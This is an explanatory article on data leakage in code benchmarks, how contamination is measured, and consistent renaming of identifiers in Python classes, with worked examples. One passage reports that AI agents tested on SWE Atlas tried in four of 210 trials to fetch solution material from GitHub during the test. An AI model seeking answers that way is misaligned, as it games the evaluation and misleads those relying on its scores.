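# Data leakage in code benchmarks and the renaming of identifiers in whole classes as a remedy

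## Code benchmarks, leakage and identifiers

Data leakage occurs in a code benchmark when a language model's training data includes the benchmark's test programs or close variants of them. Many papers call it contamination. Language models learn to program largely from public code on sites such as GitHub, and benchmark developers publish their tasks in the same places. A model tested on a program from its training data may reproduce a stored answer, in which case its score overstates how well it handles new programs. One easy remedy is to consistently replace the names that the programmer chose for classes, methods and variables, so that the test program runs exactly as before but no longer matches the published copy. Researchers disagree about how to interpret the resulting scores because they disagree about what names contribute to a program.

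### How a code benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. An item in a code benchmark usually has three parts: a description of the task, a reference solution, and a set of tests, which are short programs that run the answer on chosen inputs and check the results against the expected ones. The tests are hidden only in the sense that the model is given the task description without them. Once a benchmark is published, anyone can download the tests along with the rest of it, and so can the crawlers that gather training data.

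The usual score is Pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves on a single attempt. It is the simplest member of a family. If a model gives n answers to a task and c of them pass every test, the chance that at least one of k answers drawn from the n is correct is

Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. With five answers of which two pass, Pass@1 is 2/5, or 0.4, and Pass@3 is 1 − 1/10, or 0.9.

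Five kinds of task recur in work on leakage and renaming. The most familiar is writing code from a description, as in HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, lists both as function-level benchmarks that unit tests mark as pass or fail. In completion, the model fills a gap, from one operator to a whole method body, in mostly complete code. In output prediction, the model receives finished code and an input, and has to predict the result without running the code. In summarisation, it describes what a piece of code is for. Unit tests cannot mark prose, so *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to grade the summaries. The largest task is repairing a repository (a whole software project). SWE-bench, described in the survey *Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025),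 has 2,294 such tasks, drawn from reported issues and their fixes in 12 well-known Python projects.

A leaked benchmark helps a model on a code-writing task if the model has memorized the solution. In output prediction, the prompt already contains the code, so the model would benefit instead from having memorized the expected value from the tests.

### ClassEval

Early benchmarks mostly tested standalone functions, but the study that introduced ClassEval cites earlier work in which only 30% of methods in open-source projects were independent of the code around them. A class combines data (its fields) with the functions that act on the data (its methods). A class-level test item is a whole class with several methods that share state.

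*ClassEval* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2023) was the first benchmark of this kind, with 100 Python classes and 412 methods. The average class has 33.1 tests and 45.7 lines of code, compared with 11.5 lines for a HumanEval solution. Most of the methods (314, or 76.2%) use a field of the class or call another of its methods.

In one item, the class simulates a vending machine. The model receives a skeleton with the class name, a description, and a constructor that sets up the fields `inventory` and `balance`. The skeleton also gives a signature and description for each method, such as `purchase_item` and `restock_item`, and the model has to write the bodies. Some tests call a single method and check the fields as well as the returned value. Others insert a coin, buy a Coke, restock, and check the state after each step. A class counts as solved only if it passes all the tests.

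Generating whole classes was hard for models in 2023. In the conference version of *Evaluating Large Language Models in Class-Level Code Generation*, GPT-4 solved 37.0% of the classes, compared with 85.4% of HumanEval. Those scores are now out of date. A later study, summarised in *OpenClassGen* (2025), found that models reached 84–89% correctness on synthetic benchmarks but only 25–34% on real-world code. *ClassEval-Pro* (2026) is intended as a harder successor.

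Du and colleagues wrote everything by hand, in about 500 person-hours, to keep the tasks out of training data. Writing tasks by hand keeps out copied text but does much less to make the problems new. The team took topics from HumanEval and MBPP, from the public index of Python packages and from brainstorming, and the results include Minesweeper, a CSV file processor and a movie booking system, which programmers have written many times.

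This protection also lasted only until August 2023, when the team released ClassEval on GitHub and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Only models with a later training cutoff, the date after which their makers collected no more data, could have trained on the published benchmark. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding in a Bubble?*, give this reason for renaming the identifiers in ClassEval's code and task descriptions before using it with four recent models. They rightly call leakage a risk, since a later cutoff does not prove that a particular model trained on the benchmark.

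### Leakage, memorisation and inflated scores

Leakage comes in degrees. The plainest case is an exact copy, where the training data contain the test item word for word, apart from formatting. A variant solves the same problem in different text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call variants semantic duplicates, meaning that learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. In one of their examples, the MBPP task is to flatten a nested list. The MBPP solution uses an explicit stack, while the matching training document uses a recursive function. The two share almost no lines, but a programmer who had learnt the recursive version could pass the MBPP tests with it.

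Code that resembles a test item in topic or style but doesn't contain the answer is different from leaked code, and probably no one could learn to program without it. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model further on the texts closest in meaning to the test items by a numerical measure, leaving out duplicates, and accuracy barely changed. They used MuSR, a reasoning benchmark with no code in it, so the result only suggests that the same holds for programs. The line between similar and leaked material is also unclear. *Excess Separability* (2026) counts the source document behind a test item and later discussion of the benchmark as contamination too. For code, that would include the project file an item came from or a blog post that explains the solution.

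Under the functional definition, renaming does not remove a leak. A renamed class has the same logic as the original, so an original in the training data is a semantic duplicate of the renamed item. Renaming turns an exact copy into a variant, and at best the model makes less use of the leak.

Leakage is a property of the data, memorisation of the model, and score inflation of the measurement. A model has memorised an item if it has stored the item and can reproduce some of it. A score is inflated if it is higher than the same model would get on comparable code that it had never trained on. People easily infer memorisation from leakage, and an inflated score from memorisation, but both inferences are mistaken.

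Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, tested whether a model that memorises test items also scores higher on them. They trained BERT, an early language model, on Wikipedia mixed with labelled items from a classification test, and held back a comparable set of test items. They measured memorisation as the gap in accuracy between the included and held-back items when the model had to fill in a missing label, and exploitation as the same gap when the model performed the task itself after the usual further training. In one run, memorisation was 15 points and exploitation less than 1. With 200 copies of each item in a smaller corpus, the figures rose to 60 and almost 40. When the items came early in training, exploitation exceeded memorisation, which suggests that a model can hold useful traces that a direct test of recall misses. These were small models sorting sentences, and Magar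 and Schwartz warn that some results may not carry over to larger ones, but the first of these runs is enough to show that a model can memorise test items with little effect on its score.

Showing that benchmark scores are inflated requires a comparison with unseen code, meaning code written after the model's training cutoff or otherwise known to be absent from its training data. A date after the cutoff does not guarantee that code is unseen. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *CODECLEANER* that developers paste old code into new projects and increasingly let AI assistants write code, so a new file can contain text that is years old.

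### Overlap and familiarity

Developers rarely disclose their training data in full, so researchers fall back on indirect measures. Where a corpus is open to search, they can compute an overlap ratio:

overlap ratio = characters in matching stretches / all characters

Cao and colleagues count a stretch of code as matching if 50 consecutive characters, ignoring spaces, also occur in The Stack, a large collection of openly licensed code from GitHub. In their example, a function from the Python library scikit-learn, 200 of the 488 characters lie in matching stretches, a share of 0.41.

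A 50-character match is seldom a coincidence. *Data Portraits* (2023), which introduced the look-up tool, reports that in a large sample of text only about 1.6% of 50-character stretches turned up again elsewhere, against 79% of 10-character ones. The tool stores only the stretches that begin at every fiftieth character of the corpus, in a compressed index. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) notes that a query therefore needs at least 99 characters and that the index occasionally reports a match that does not exist. A more serious limit is that the ratio measures only matching text. One altered character breaks every stretch that contains it, whether or not it changes the meaning, and the recursive list-flattener would score close to zero against its MBPP counterpart.

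A familiarity score needs no corpus, only the probabilities that the model assigns to a text. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give each token a probability in the light of the ones before it. Perplexity averages over all N tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens) )

Low perplexity means that the model predicted the text well. Min-K% Prob, which Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed, averages over only the worst-predicted tokens:

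Min-K% Prob = (1/E) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens), over the E least probable tokens

where E is K% of the total. Shi and colleagues found that K = 20 worked best. Their hypothesis is that an unseen text tends to contain a few words that the model did not expect, while a text from the training data contains fewer. A score nearer zero is thus a sign that the text was in training.

Suppose the line `self.balance = 0` is split into five tokens, and the model gives `balance` a probability of 1/64 and the other four 1/2 each. The product is 1/1024, its fifth root is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. With K = 20, Min-K% Prob uses only the least likely token, the identifier `balance`, and equals log(1/64), or −4.16. A second line of five tokens, each with probability 1/4, also has a perplexity of 4, but its Min-K% Prob is −1.39. The higher score suggests that the second line is more likely to have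 been in the training data, even though the perplexities are equal.

Shi and colleagues tested their score on old Wikipedia pages and on pages about events after the models' training. It reached an average AUC of 0.72, against 0.67 for perplexity. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen seen text outranks a randomly chosen unseen one, and guessing gives 0.5. The score is therefore better than guessing, but too unreliable to judge whether a model has seen a particular program. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) cites evidence that methods which never search the training data do not detect contamination accurately. Conventional code also confounds the score, because it is easy to predict whether or not the model trained on it.

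### What names do

An identifier is a name that a programmer chose for a class, method, field, parameter or variable. Python uses it as a label, to connect each use of a thing with its definition. If every occurrence of the label changes together, in the tests as well as in the class, each use still finds the same definition and the program behaves as before. A restocking method for the vending machine might read:

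```python
def restock_item(self, item_name, quantity):
    if item_name in self.inventory:
        self.inventory[item_name]['quantity'] += quantity
        return True
    return False
```

With placeholder names, which show only the role of each identifier, it becomes:

```python
def method1(self, var1, var2):
    if var1 in self.var3:
        self.var3[var1]['quantity'] += var2
        return True
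    return False
```

The original and renamed versions return the same values for the same inputs, but the renamed version is much harder for a person to understand. The names in the original show that the code restocks a machine. In the renamed version, a reader sees code that adds a number to an entry in some table, and the best remaining hint of its purpose is the string `'quantity'`, which is unchanged because it is data, not an identifier.

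Le and colleagues describe code as having two channels. Structure determines what a program does, and naming conveys what it is for. Language models draw on both. GPT-4o recognised the game in ClassEval's Minesweeper class, but when the names were replaced, it described updates to a grid line by line and never identified the game.

A model may score lower on a renamed class because it no longer recalls the original or because the new names make the code harder to follow. Le and colleagues, who found lower scores even in output prediction, lean towards the first explanation. On their reading, familiar names act as cues that retrieve stored pairs of code and output, so renaming removes the cues and the original score was inflated. But the names also carried information. Even a reader with no memory of the class would find `var3` harder to keep track of than `inventory`, so the score could fall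 without any leakage. Both effects can occur in the same class, and a drop on a class that may have leaked shows only their sum. Unseen code can serve as a control, because a model cannot recall a program it never trained on. If renaming lowers the score there as well, lost memory of the program is not the reason.

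## How test programs get into training data and what that does to scores

### Routes into the training data

Test programs enter training data most directly through a copy of the benchmark. QuixBugs is a set of 40 classic algorithms, each with a bug on a single line, and all 40 occur in the training data of StarCoder, a 2023 code model with a published training corpus. *LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) traced them to a clone of the benchmark's GitHub repository. Anyone can clone or fork a public repository, so a developer who excludes the official one may still collect copies. Zhou and colleagues advise developers to scan repository names for benchmark names. Such a scan would have caught this clone, but not a copy in a folder of an unrelated project.

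Test items can also be in the training data before the benchmark exists, if they come from open-source projects. BugsInPy, a collection of real Python bugs, draws on 17 projects, and Zhou and colleagues found six of those projects in StarCoder's training data. BigCloneBench, which tests whether a tool can recognise copied Java code, shares 504 items with a single repository. SWE-bench has the same weakness, because its issues and their fixes were public on GitHub before the benchmark existed. If a model's training data includes a later version of one of those projects, it probably includes the repaired code too.

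People also publish solutions. APPS is a set of 10,000 programming problems from coding websites, and many users of such sites post their answers on GitHub. Of the repositories that matched APPS problems, 36 had "leetcode" in their names, after a popular site for practising interview questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) also lists blog posts and teaching materials as sources, which often keep the structure of a problem but change its wording.

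After training a model on crawled text, developers fine-tune it on smaller collections of instructions and answers, which may include benchmark questions or close imitations. Reddy M and Karmakar also list deliberate inclusion by developers who want a higher place on a leaderboard. Leaks also pass from one model to another. WizardCoder and OctoPack started from StarCoder, and CodeShell's developers reused StarCoder's training data, so whatever leaked into StarCoder probably affected all three models.

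Test programs can also enter training data by a newer route, through code written by other models. An assistant may reproduce a solution it has memorised, a developer may publish it, and a later crawl may collect it, perhaps with different names and no link to the original. It is unclear how often this happens. The files in StarCoder's corpus date from 2015 to 2022, mostly before AI assistants were widely used, so searching that corpus can't provide an estimate.

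### Searches of open training data

Zhou and colleagues compared 83 benchmarks in Python, Java and C/C++ with the 46 million files in those languages that StarCoder trained on. That makes some 1.7 trillion pairs of texts, so the first pass had to be cheap. They broke each text into pairs of neighbouring words and used a hashing technique, MinHash, to pick out texts that seemed to have many pairs in common. For these candidates they computed

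Jaccard similarity = word pairs found in both texts / distinct word pairs in the two texts together

and kept those above 0.7. Eight experienced programmers then checked the roughly 6,700 remaining matches, with two people reading each, and confirmed 1,950 as duplicates.

The programmers counted a copy with renamed identifiers as a duplicate, but few such copies can have reached them, because the search compares word pairs and renaming changes many of these. For example, the vending machine's restocking method has 16 distinct word pairs with its original names and 17 with placeholder names. The two versions share only four, so their similarity is 4/29, or 0.14.

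On most benchmarks it found little. Of the 33 that test code generation, 26 had no leaked items at all. The exceptions were mostly benchmarks with an obvious source in the corpus:

| Benchmark | Task | Leaked items | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuixBugs | Repairing algorithms | 40 of 40 | 100% |
| BigCloneBench | Recognising copied code | 508 of 912 | 55.7% |
| BugsInPy | Repairing real bugs | 55 of 501 | 11.0% |
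| SWE-bench Verified | Resolving reported issues | 53 of 500 | 10.6% |
| HumanEval | Writing functions | 3 of 164 | 1.8% |
| APPS | Writing programs | 108 of 10,000 | 1.1% |
| MBPP | Writing functions | 4 of 974 | 0.4% |
| ClassEval | Writing classes | 0 of 100 | 0% |

Zhou and colleagues report 10.8% for APPS, which looks like a misplaced decimal point, since they also give its size as 10,000. Their average for the Python benchmarks is 4.8%, but it falls to about 2% without QuixBugs.

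The zero result for ClassEval suggests that writing the classes by hand kept copied text out of them. The result can't be extended to later models, because the corpus ends in 2022, before the benchmark's release.

Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched part of the same corpus, The Stack, and found far more. They also searched the GitHub portion of the Pile, an older collection of mixed text. For each item in HumanEval and in the test portion of MBPP, they compared the reference solution with every stretch of text of the same length in the files, scoring each stretch by how few edits would turn it into the solution. They rescored the 500 closest matches with Dolos, a plagiarism detector for students' programs that compares syntax trees, which represent the structure of code without its names. Each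 item's final score, out of 100, was the higher of the two scores.

One MBPP task asks whether all the numbers in a list are different. The Stack contains a function called `is_simple` that applies the same test to a graph. Its similarity to the MBPP solution was 79 for text and 93 for structure. Dolos, which measures structural similarity, is useful here because it ignores names, so it can detect renamed copies that MinHash can miss.

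Riddell and colleagues counted a benchmark solution as present in the training data if its similarity score was 100. By that standard, The Stack contained 20.8% of the MBPP solutions and 18.9% of the HumanEval solutions, while the Pile contained 3.6% and 12.2%. The Stack's developers had already tried to remove both benchmarks by matching strings, but evidently missed some solutions.

The same corpus thus yields 0.4% for MBPP in one study and 20.8% in the other. The main reason is probably that Zhou and colleagues compared test items with whole files. A ten-line function contains only a small share of the word pairs in a file of several hundred lines, so even an exact copy gets a low similarity score. Riddell and colleagues searched within files, but their method produces some false matches. In one case, the reference solution counts the positive numbers in a list, while the code scored as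 a "perfect" match counts values that are zero or below. Short functions often have the same structure but different purposes. A leakage rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how matches were identified.

### Were the leaked items easier?

The largest StarCoderBase model, with 15.5 billion parameters, was trained on The Stack. It solved 71.2% of the 104 MBPP items it had seen and 33.8% of the other 396. Leakage may explain much of this gap, but the seen items may also be easier, because simple functions are more likely to appear in public code. A model might do well on them without having seen those particular solutions.

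Riddell and colleagues checked whether the 104 items StarCoderBase had seen were simply easy, using a second model, CodeGen-NL-16B. It was trained on the Pile, which had perfect matches for only two of those items. CodeGen-NL-16B solved 11.5% of the 104, compared with 19.6% of all 500 items and about 22% of the rest. The 104 items were therefore, if anything, harder than average for a model that had not seen them.

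This is the best control in either study, but some of the "seen" items match common patterns, not leaked solutions. The check also does not work for HumanEval. StarCoderBase solved 64.5% of the 31 seen items there and 22.6% of the others, but 16 of the 31 were also in the Pile, so there is no comparable model trained without them.

The best-known figure in this literature comes from Zhou and colleagues, who compared the leaked problems in the test half of APPS with the rest. StarCoder-7B's Pass@1 was 4.9 times as high on the leaked problems (4.4%) as on the others (0.9%). With three attempts, its scores were 13.3% and 2.2%. But APPS ranges from introductory exercises to competition problems, and beginners' exercises probably attract more posted solutions than hard ones, so the leaked problems may be easier. Without a breakdown by difficulty, or results from a model that had not seen the leaked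 problems, one can't say how much of the difference comes from memorization.

The ratio is also based on very few successes. Even if all 108 leaked problems had been in the test half, 4.4% of them would be fewer than five. A ratio also makes a small difference look large when both scores are close to zero, and the gap here is 3.5 percentage points.

A model may also fail on a problem whose solution appears many times in its training data. One MBPP task is to compute the sum n + (n − 2) + (n − 4) and so on. Riddell and colleagues found ten or more similar programs in The Stack, which StarCoderBase was trained on, yet the model wrote a function that adds up every integer below n. It apparently did not connect the task description with those programs.

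### How much leakage adds to a score

Let p be the share of items a model would solve if none had leaked, f the share that did leak, and q its solve rate on those. If the leaked items are of average difficulty, then

measured score = (1 − f) × p + f × q

inflation = f × (q − p)

Suppose a model's true solve rate on a benchmark is 40%, but a quarter of the items leaked into its training data and it solves 90% of those. Its score is 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 90 = 52.5%, which is 12.5 points too high.

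The formula gives very different inflation for the two real cases. On MBPP, StarCoderBase had f = 20.8% and a gap of 37.4 points between seen and unseen items, so the seen items raised its score by 7.8 points, from 33.8% to 41.6%. On APPS, f was at most 2.2% (108 of 5,000). The model solved leaked problems 4.9 times as often as the others, but the gap was only 3.5 points, so leakage raised its overall score by less than a tenth of a point.

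Leakage distorts comparisons between models more easily. Suppose one model has a true solve rate of 40% but solves 90% of the items that leaked into its training data. If a quarter of the benchmark leaked, it scores 52.5% and appears well ahead of a second model that has a true solve rate of 45% and saw none of the items. The order reverses once more than a tenth of the items have leaked to the weaker model, because 0.1 × (90 − 40) equals the five points that separate the two. If a quarter had leaked to both, and both solved 90% of the leaked items, the better model would score about 56% and stay in front, though by less than its true lead. Unequal leakage is the greater danger to a ranking, and it could easily occur when developers use different corpora and filters.

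In Riddell and colleagues' data, leakage accounted for only part of one model's lead over another. On the full MBPP test, StarCoderBase scored 23.8 points higher than Pythia-12B, which was trained on the Pile. After they removed every item with a match score above 80, the lead fell to 13.9 points. The ranking of the three models they tested did not change. However, they removed different items for each model, so the two remaining scores are not from quite the same test. Zhou and colleagues point out that comparisons between language models and conventional program-analysis tools are also unequal, because the tools have no training data into which a benchmark could leak.

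The most direct evidence for whole classes comes from leakage that researchers caused on purpose. In *Keep Evaluation Fair*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on benchmark items. Pass@1 on ClassEval rose from 24% to 34% for Qwen2.5-Coder and by 7 to 12 points for the other three. Some of that gain may have come from practice at writing classes in the benchmark's style, which training on similar classes from elsewhere might also have provided.

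### Inferring leakage without the training data

Where the training data are secret, outsiders have only the model's behaviour to go on. Membership inference is the attempt to tell from that behaviour whether a particular text was in the training data. The familiarity scores are a simple form of it, and they perform badly on code. Zhou and colleagues tried perplexity on 1,300 benchmark items, half of them leaked. Zhao and colleagues put the accuracy of that test at around 40–50%, no better than tossing a coin. (Both teams use the name DetectLeak, but for different things. Zhou and colleagues mean their search of the corpus with its manual checks, while Zhao and colleagues mean the perplexity test.)

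Zhao and colleagues propose a more elaborate method, CGMIA. It uses a shadow model, a stand-in whose training data the researchers control. They fine-tune the shadow model on some items from a benchmark and hold back an equal number, so they know which items it has seen. Then they have it attempt every item in both sets five times.

For every answer they record four features:

- its similarity to the reference solution on CodeBLEU, a measure that takes account of syntax and meaning
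- the number of edits that separate it from the reference
- its perplexity
- whether it passes all the tests

They also run the answers and the reference through CodeBERT, an older code model that turns each program into a list of 768 numbers representing its content. They then train a classifier, a small neural network, on all these numbers to separate the items in the shadow model's training data from the rest. To test another model, they give it the same tasks, compute the same features and apply the classifier. This requires only an interface that returns token probabilities along with the code, not the model's weights.

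CGMIA did well when the researchers had planted the leak themselves through fine-tuning and used the same kind of model as shadow and target. Averaged over eight benchmarks, its precision (the share of flagged items that had leaked) was between 82% and 92%, depending on the model, and its recall (the share of leaked items that it flagged) was between 83% and 89%. On ClassEval, the AUC ranged from 0.88 to 0.94. But fine-tuning exposes a model to each item repeatedly and late in training. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this may leave stronger traces than a chance appearance in a huge corpus.

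For a more realistic test, they used the known leak in StarCoder-7B, mixing the 108 leaked APPS problems with 108 others chosen at random. Depending on the shadow model, CGMIA found 65–69% of the leaked problems, with a precision of 59–64%. These figures imply that it also flagged about 40% of the problems with no known leak. Some of those may have leaked unnoticed, so the true false-alarm rate could be lower.

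With error rates like these, a CGMIA result is only weak evidence about a single item. If 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 items had leaked, a recall of 67% and false alarms on 40% of the rest would mean that CGMIA flagged 67 leaked items and 360 others. A flag would raise the probability that an item had leaked from 10% to 16%, and the absence of a flag would lower it to about 6%. Neither change is large enough to justify removing an item or accusing a developer of training on it.

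Part of the problem is that the features can suggest leakage where there is none. A capable model passes the tests on items it has never seen, and if a task has one natural solution, the model's answer will resemble the reference anyway. Zhao and colleagues also warn that CGMIA may miss leakage if someone rewrites the reference code before training on it, because the model's answers need no longer resemble the published solution.

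### SWE-bench Verified and screening for memorised items

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks checked by human reviewers, was for a time one of the main tests for coding models. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on it and, according to *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), gave contamination as the reason. The concern was plausible, since Zhou and colleagues had already matched 53 of the 500 tasks to StarCoder's training data.

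Anthropic still uses SWE-bench Verified but screens it for memorised problems. Its release notes for Claude Opus 4.7, as Raghavendra and colleagues report, describe checking this and two related benchmarks for problems that show signs of memorisation and leaving the flagged ones out of the main results. This is better than ignoring the issue, but the score then depends on how the screen identifies memorisation. If it flags answers because they resemble the official fix, it will also remove easy tasks that have only one sensible fix, which lowers the score for a reason unrelated to memorisation. A screen that looks only for close copies will miss cases where the model has memorised the idea of a fix but writes it differently.

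Scale AI, which built SWE Atlas, described in more detail how it screened for leakage. The benchmark has 284 tasks from 18 open-source projects. Some are refactoring tasks, in which a model reorganises code without changing its behaviour. Experts wrote new task descriptions, but the reference solutions for the refactoring tasks come from changes the projects had already made in public. Raghavendra and colleagues chose projects under copyleft licences because they think developers of commercial models are unlikely to train on such code. They also deleted each project's version history so that a model could not look up later changes.

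The check for memorisation compared the lines added by every successful answer with those in the reference solution, again using Jaccard similarity, but this time on whole lines. A model that reproduced the reference would score close to 1. On the refactoring tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.51 and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.35. On the test-writing tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 averaged between 0.08 and 0.11.

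These figures make wholesale copying unlikely. They are weaker evidence about partial memory, because nobody knows how similar two independent solutions to the same refactoring task would be. Many of the tasks also specify the new code's interface, which forces some lines to match. An average of 0.51 could also include a few answers that are nearly identical to the reference. Raghavendra and colleagues treat the result as a sign that models can't solve the tasks just by reciting the reference, not as proof that nothing leaked.

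Raghavendra and colleagues also checked for leakage during the test itself, because the models worked as agents with internet access and could have searched for the solution. In four of 210 trials, a model looked for material on the part of GitHub that serves raw files. All four attempts failed, but the researchers recommend running future tests offline.

### Evidence that some scores change little

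Leakage does not always change scores much. When Riddell and colleagues removed the MBPP items that Pythia-12B had seen, its score fell from 17.8% to 17.0%. StarCoder-7B's APPS score would hardly change either. Most of the code-generation benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues searched for were absent from StarCoder's data, at least as near copies of whole files.

Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects, is a more disputed case. It dates from 2014, its fixes are public, and many researchers suspect that models have memorised them. *ASAD* (Majdoub, Ben Charrada and Touati, 2026) uses it to test a debugging system that assigns more agents to harder bugs, and argues that leakage had little influence on the results. It cites earlier work in which Defects4J had the highest risk of memorisation among the benchmarks examined, but newer models with larger training budgets, such as Llama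 3, showed much less sign of it. This evidence is relevant, but it comes from familiarity measures and shares their weaknesses.

Majdoub and colleagues' own argument against memorisation is less convincing. They reason that a model which had memorised the fixes would have scored close to 100%, whereas the best repair rate in their experiments was 32.5%. But a model that recalled a third of the fixes and could repair nothing else would score about 33%. Their stronger evidence is that their system beat simpler ones running on the same model. Any leak was available to all of them, so it can't easily explain the whole difference, though a system that makes more attempts also gets more chances to recall a fix.

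Other researchers have tested Defects4J by altering the inputs. They ran eight open code models on 19 datasets covering code generation, code understanding, security flaws and bugs, and measured how much worse each model did on novel inputs than on those it had probably seen in training. They call this difference the membership advantage. It varied widely, and StarCoder was far more sensitive than QwenCoder on certain benchmarks. On Defects4J and on CVEFixes, a collection of repaired security flaws, the advantage was unexpectedly low for all eight models. The researchers take this as a sign that the models may be generalising from the data instead of reciting it. That reading depends on the alterations, because a model that can still recognise the original input may still score well from memory.

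## How the identifiers of a class are renamed

Renaming is a common way to alter a program without changing its behaviour. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) lists 94 such alterations from earlier work, and 25 of the 28 publications it covers renamed variables. Only three renamed the fields of objects. A local variable is easy to rename because only one function uses it. Class-level renaming also changes the names of classes, methods and fields, which can appear anywhere in the program, in its tests and in the task description. If a renaming tool misses one occurrence, the program may crash or give a different answer.

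### The procedure

A renaming tool for Python can work in seven steps:

1. Parse the code into a syntax tree, which separates names from comments, strings and punctuation.
2. Build a table of names. Each entry records where the program defines a name, its scope (the part of the program in which it is valid) and every place that uses it.
3. Decide which names may change. Python and its libraries own some of them.
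4. Draw a fresh name for each of the others, checking that it doesn't collide with a name already in use.
5. Rewrite every occurrence in the code, the tests and the task description.
6. Run the tests on the original and on the renamed version, and compare the outcomes test by test.
7. Keep the map from old names to new ones, to translate a model's answers back.

The rewriting only works if the tool uses the same map from old names to new ones throughout. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) contrasts this with scrambling, which draws a new name at every occurrence, so a variable `total` might become `a` where the program sets it and `b` where the program reads it. The result looks much like a renamed program, but it loses the links between definitions and uses.

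### A worked example

The class below stores the sizes of the files in a folder, along with any folders inside it. A subclass counts zipped folders at half their size.

```python
class Folder:
    def __init__(self, files, folders=()):
        self.files = files
        self.folders = folders

    def total_size(self):
        return sum(self.files) + self.nested_size()

    def nested_size(self):
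        return sum(folder.total_size() for folder in self.folders)

class ZippedFolder(Folder):
    def total_size(self):
        return super().total_size() // 2

def test_total_size():
    photos = ZippedFolder(files=[60, 40])
    home = Folder(files=[10], folders=[photos])
    assert home.total_size() == 60
```

In `Folder`, `total_size` calls `nested_size` to get the size of the inner folders, and `nested_size` calls `total_size` on each of them. In the test, the photos take up 100 units but count as 50, so the home folder comes to 60.

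With placeholder names, the map is:

| Original name | Where the program defines it | New name |
|---|---|---|
| `Folder` | class | `class1` |
| `ZippedFolder` | class | `class2` |
| `total_size` | method of both classes | `method1` |
| `nested_size` | method of `Folder` | `method2` |
| `files` | parameter of `__init__` | `var1` |
| `folders` | parameter of `__init__` | `var2` |
| `files` | field | `var3` |
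| `folders` | field | `var4` |
| `folder` | loop variable in `nested_size` | `var5` |
| `photos` | variable in the test | `var6` |
| `home` | variable in the test | `var7` |
| `test_total_size` | test function | `test_method1` |

Applying it gives:

```python
class class1:
    def __init__(self, var1, var2=()):
        self.var3 = var1
        self.var4 = var2

    def method1(self):
        return sum(self.var3) + self.method2()

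    def method2(self):
        return sum(var5.method1() for var5 in self.var4)

class class2(class1):
    def method1(self):
        return super().method1() // 2

def test_method1():
    var6 = class2(var1=[60, 40])
    var7 = class1(var1=[10], var2=[var6])
    assert var7.method1() == 60
```

Both versions pass the test. The map has two entries for `files` because the parameter and the field are different things with the same name. It has one entry for `total_size`, although two classes define it, because a subclass can only override a method by using the same name. The test function keeps its `test` prefix because common test runners use it to find tests.

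### Why a class is harder than a function

In a standalone function, a tool can find every use of a local name, and usually the only behaviour it must preserve is the returned value. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that building tools to alter Python code was comparatively easy for such functions and hardest for whole repositories. Classes pose some of the same problems as repositories.

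The methods of a class share fields. For example, the constructor of `Folder` sets `self.files` and another method reads it, so the tool has to rename the field throughout the class, its subclasses and any test that accesses it.

Calls through objects are harder to follow because the tool has to know each object's class. In `self.nested_size()`, the object belongs to the class or one of its subclasses, but in `folder.total_size()`, the code doesn't declare what `folder` is. For a small, self-contained test item, a tool can simply rename every method call spelled `total_size`. This fails when the class shares a method name with a library. If `Folder` had its own `append` method and the tool renamed it to `method3`, the tool would also change `self.files.append(10)` to `self.files.method3(10)`, which would raise an error because `self.files` is a Python list and lists have no method of that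 name.

Renaming can break inheritance without causing an error message. Suppose the tool renames `total_size` to `method1` in `Folder` but misses it in `ZippedFolder`. The zipped folder then inherits `method1` from `Folder`, which returns 100 instead of 50 and makes the total 110. The test above would catch the mistake, but a test with only ordinary folders would pass.

New names can also collide. A Python object's fields and methods share one set of names, so if the field `files` and the method `total_size` received the same new name, the field would hide the method. Python also treats names that begin with two underscores as private to the class that uses them. If `Folder` and `ZippedFolder` each had a field called `__limit`, Python would store two separate values. Renaming both to `var8` would merge them, and one class would overwrite the other's value.

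Mahmud and colleagues dealt with such risks by renaming very little. Their tool considers only variables that a function sets by plain assignment. It skips any that the program also calls, indexes, passes as an argument, sets more than once or sets from the result of a call. They ran the full test suites of three projects, about 43,000 tests, before and after each type of alteration, and no test's outcome changed. They note that this does not prove the alterations are safe, since tests check only the behaviour they cover. The tool renames too little to be much use against leakage. It would rename nothing in the `Folder` example, and it never renames methods, whose names are among the most recognisable parts of a class.

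### Names that must stay

A tool that renames more has to know which names are out of bounds:

- keywords, such as `class`, `return` and `if`
- built-in functions and types, such as `sum`, `super` and `list`
- names from libraries, including the methods of library objects and the keyword arguments of library functions
- special methods, such as `__init__`, `__len__` and `__eq__`, which Python itself calls by name
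- methods that a library expects to find, such as `setUp` in a test class or `run` in a class that defines a thread
- any name used by outside code that the tester can't change.

The word `self` is only a convention, so a tool could rename it, but almost every Python class uses it and changing it would achieve little.

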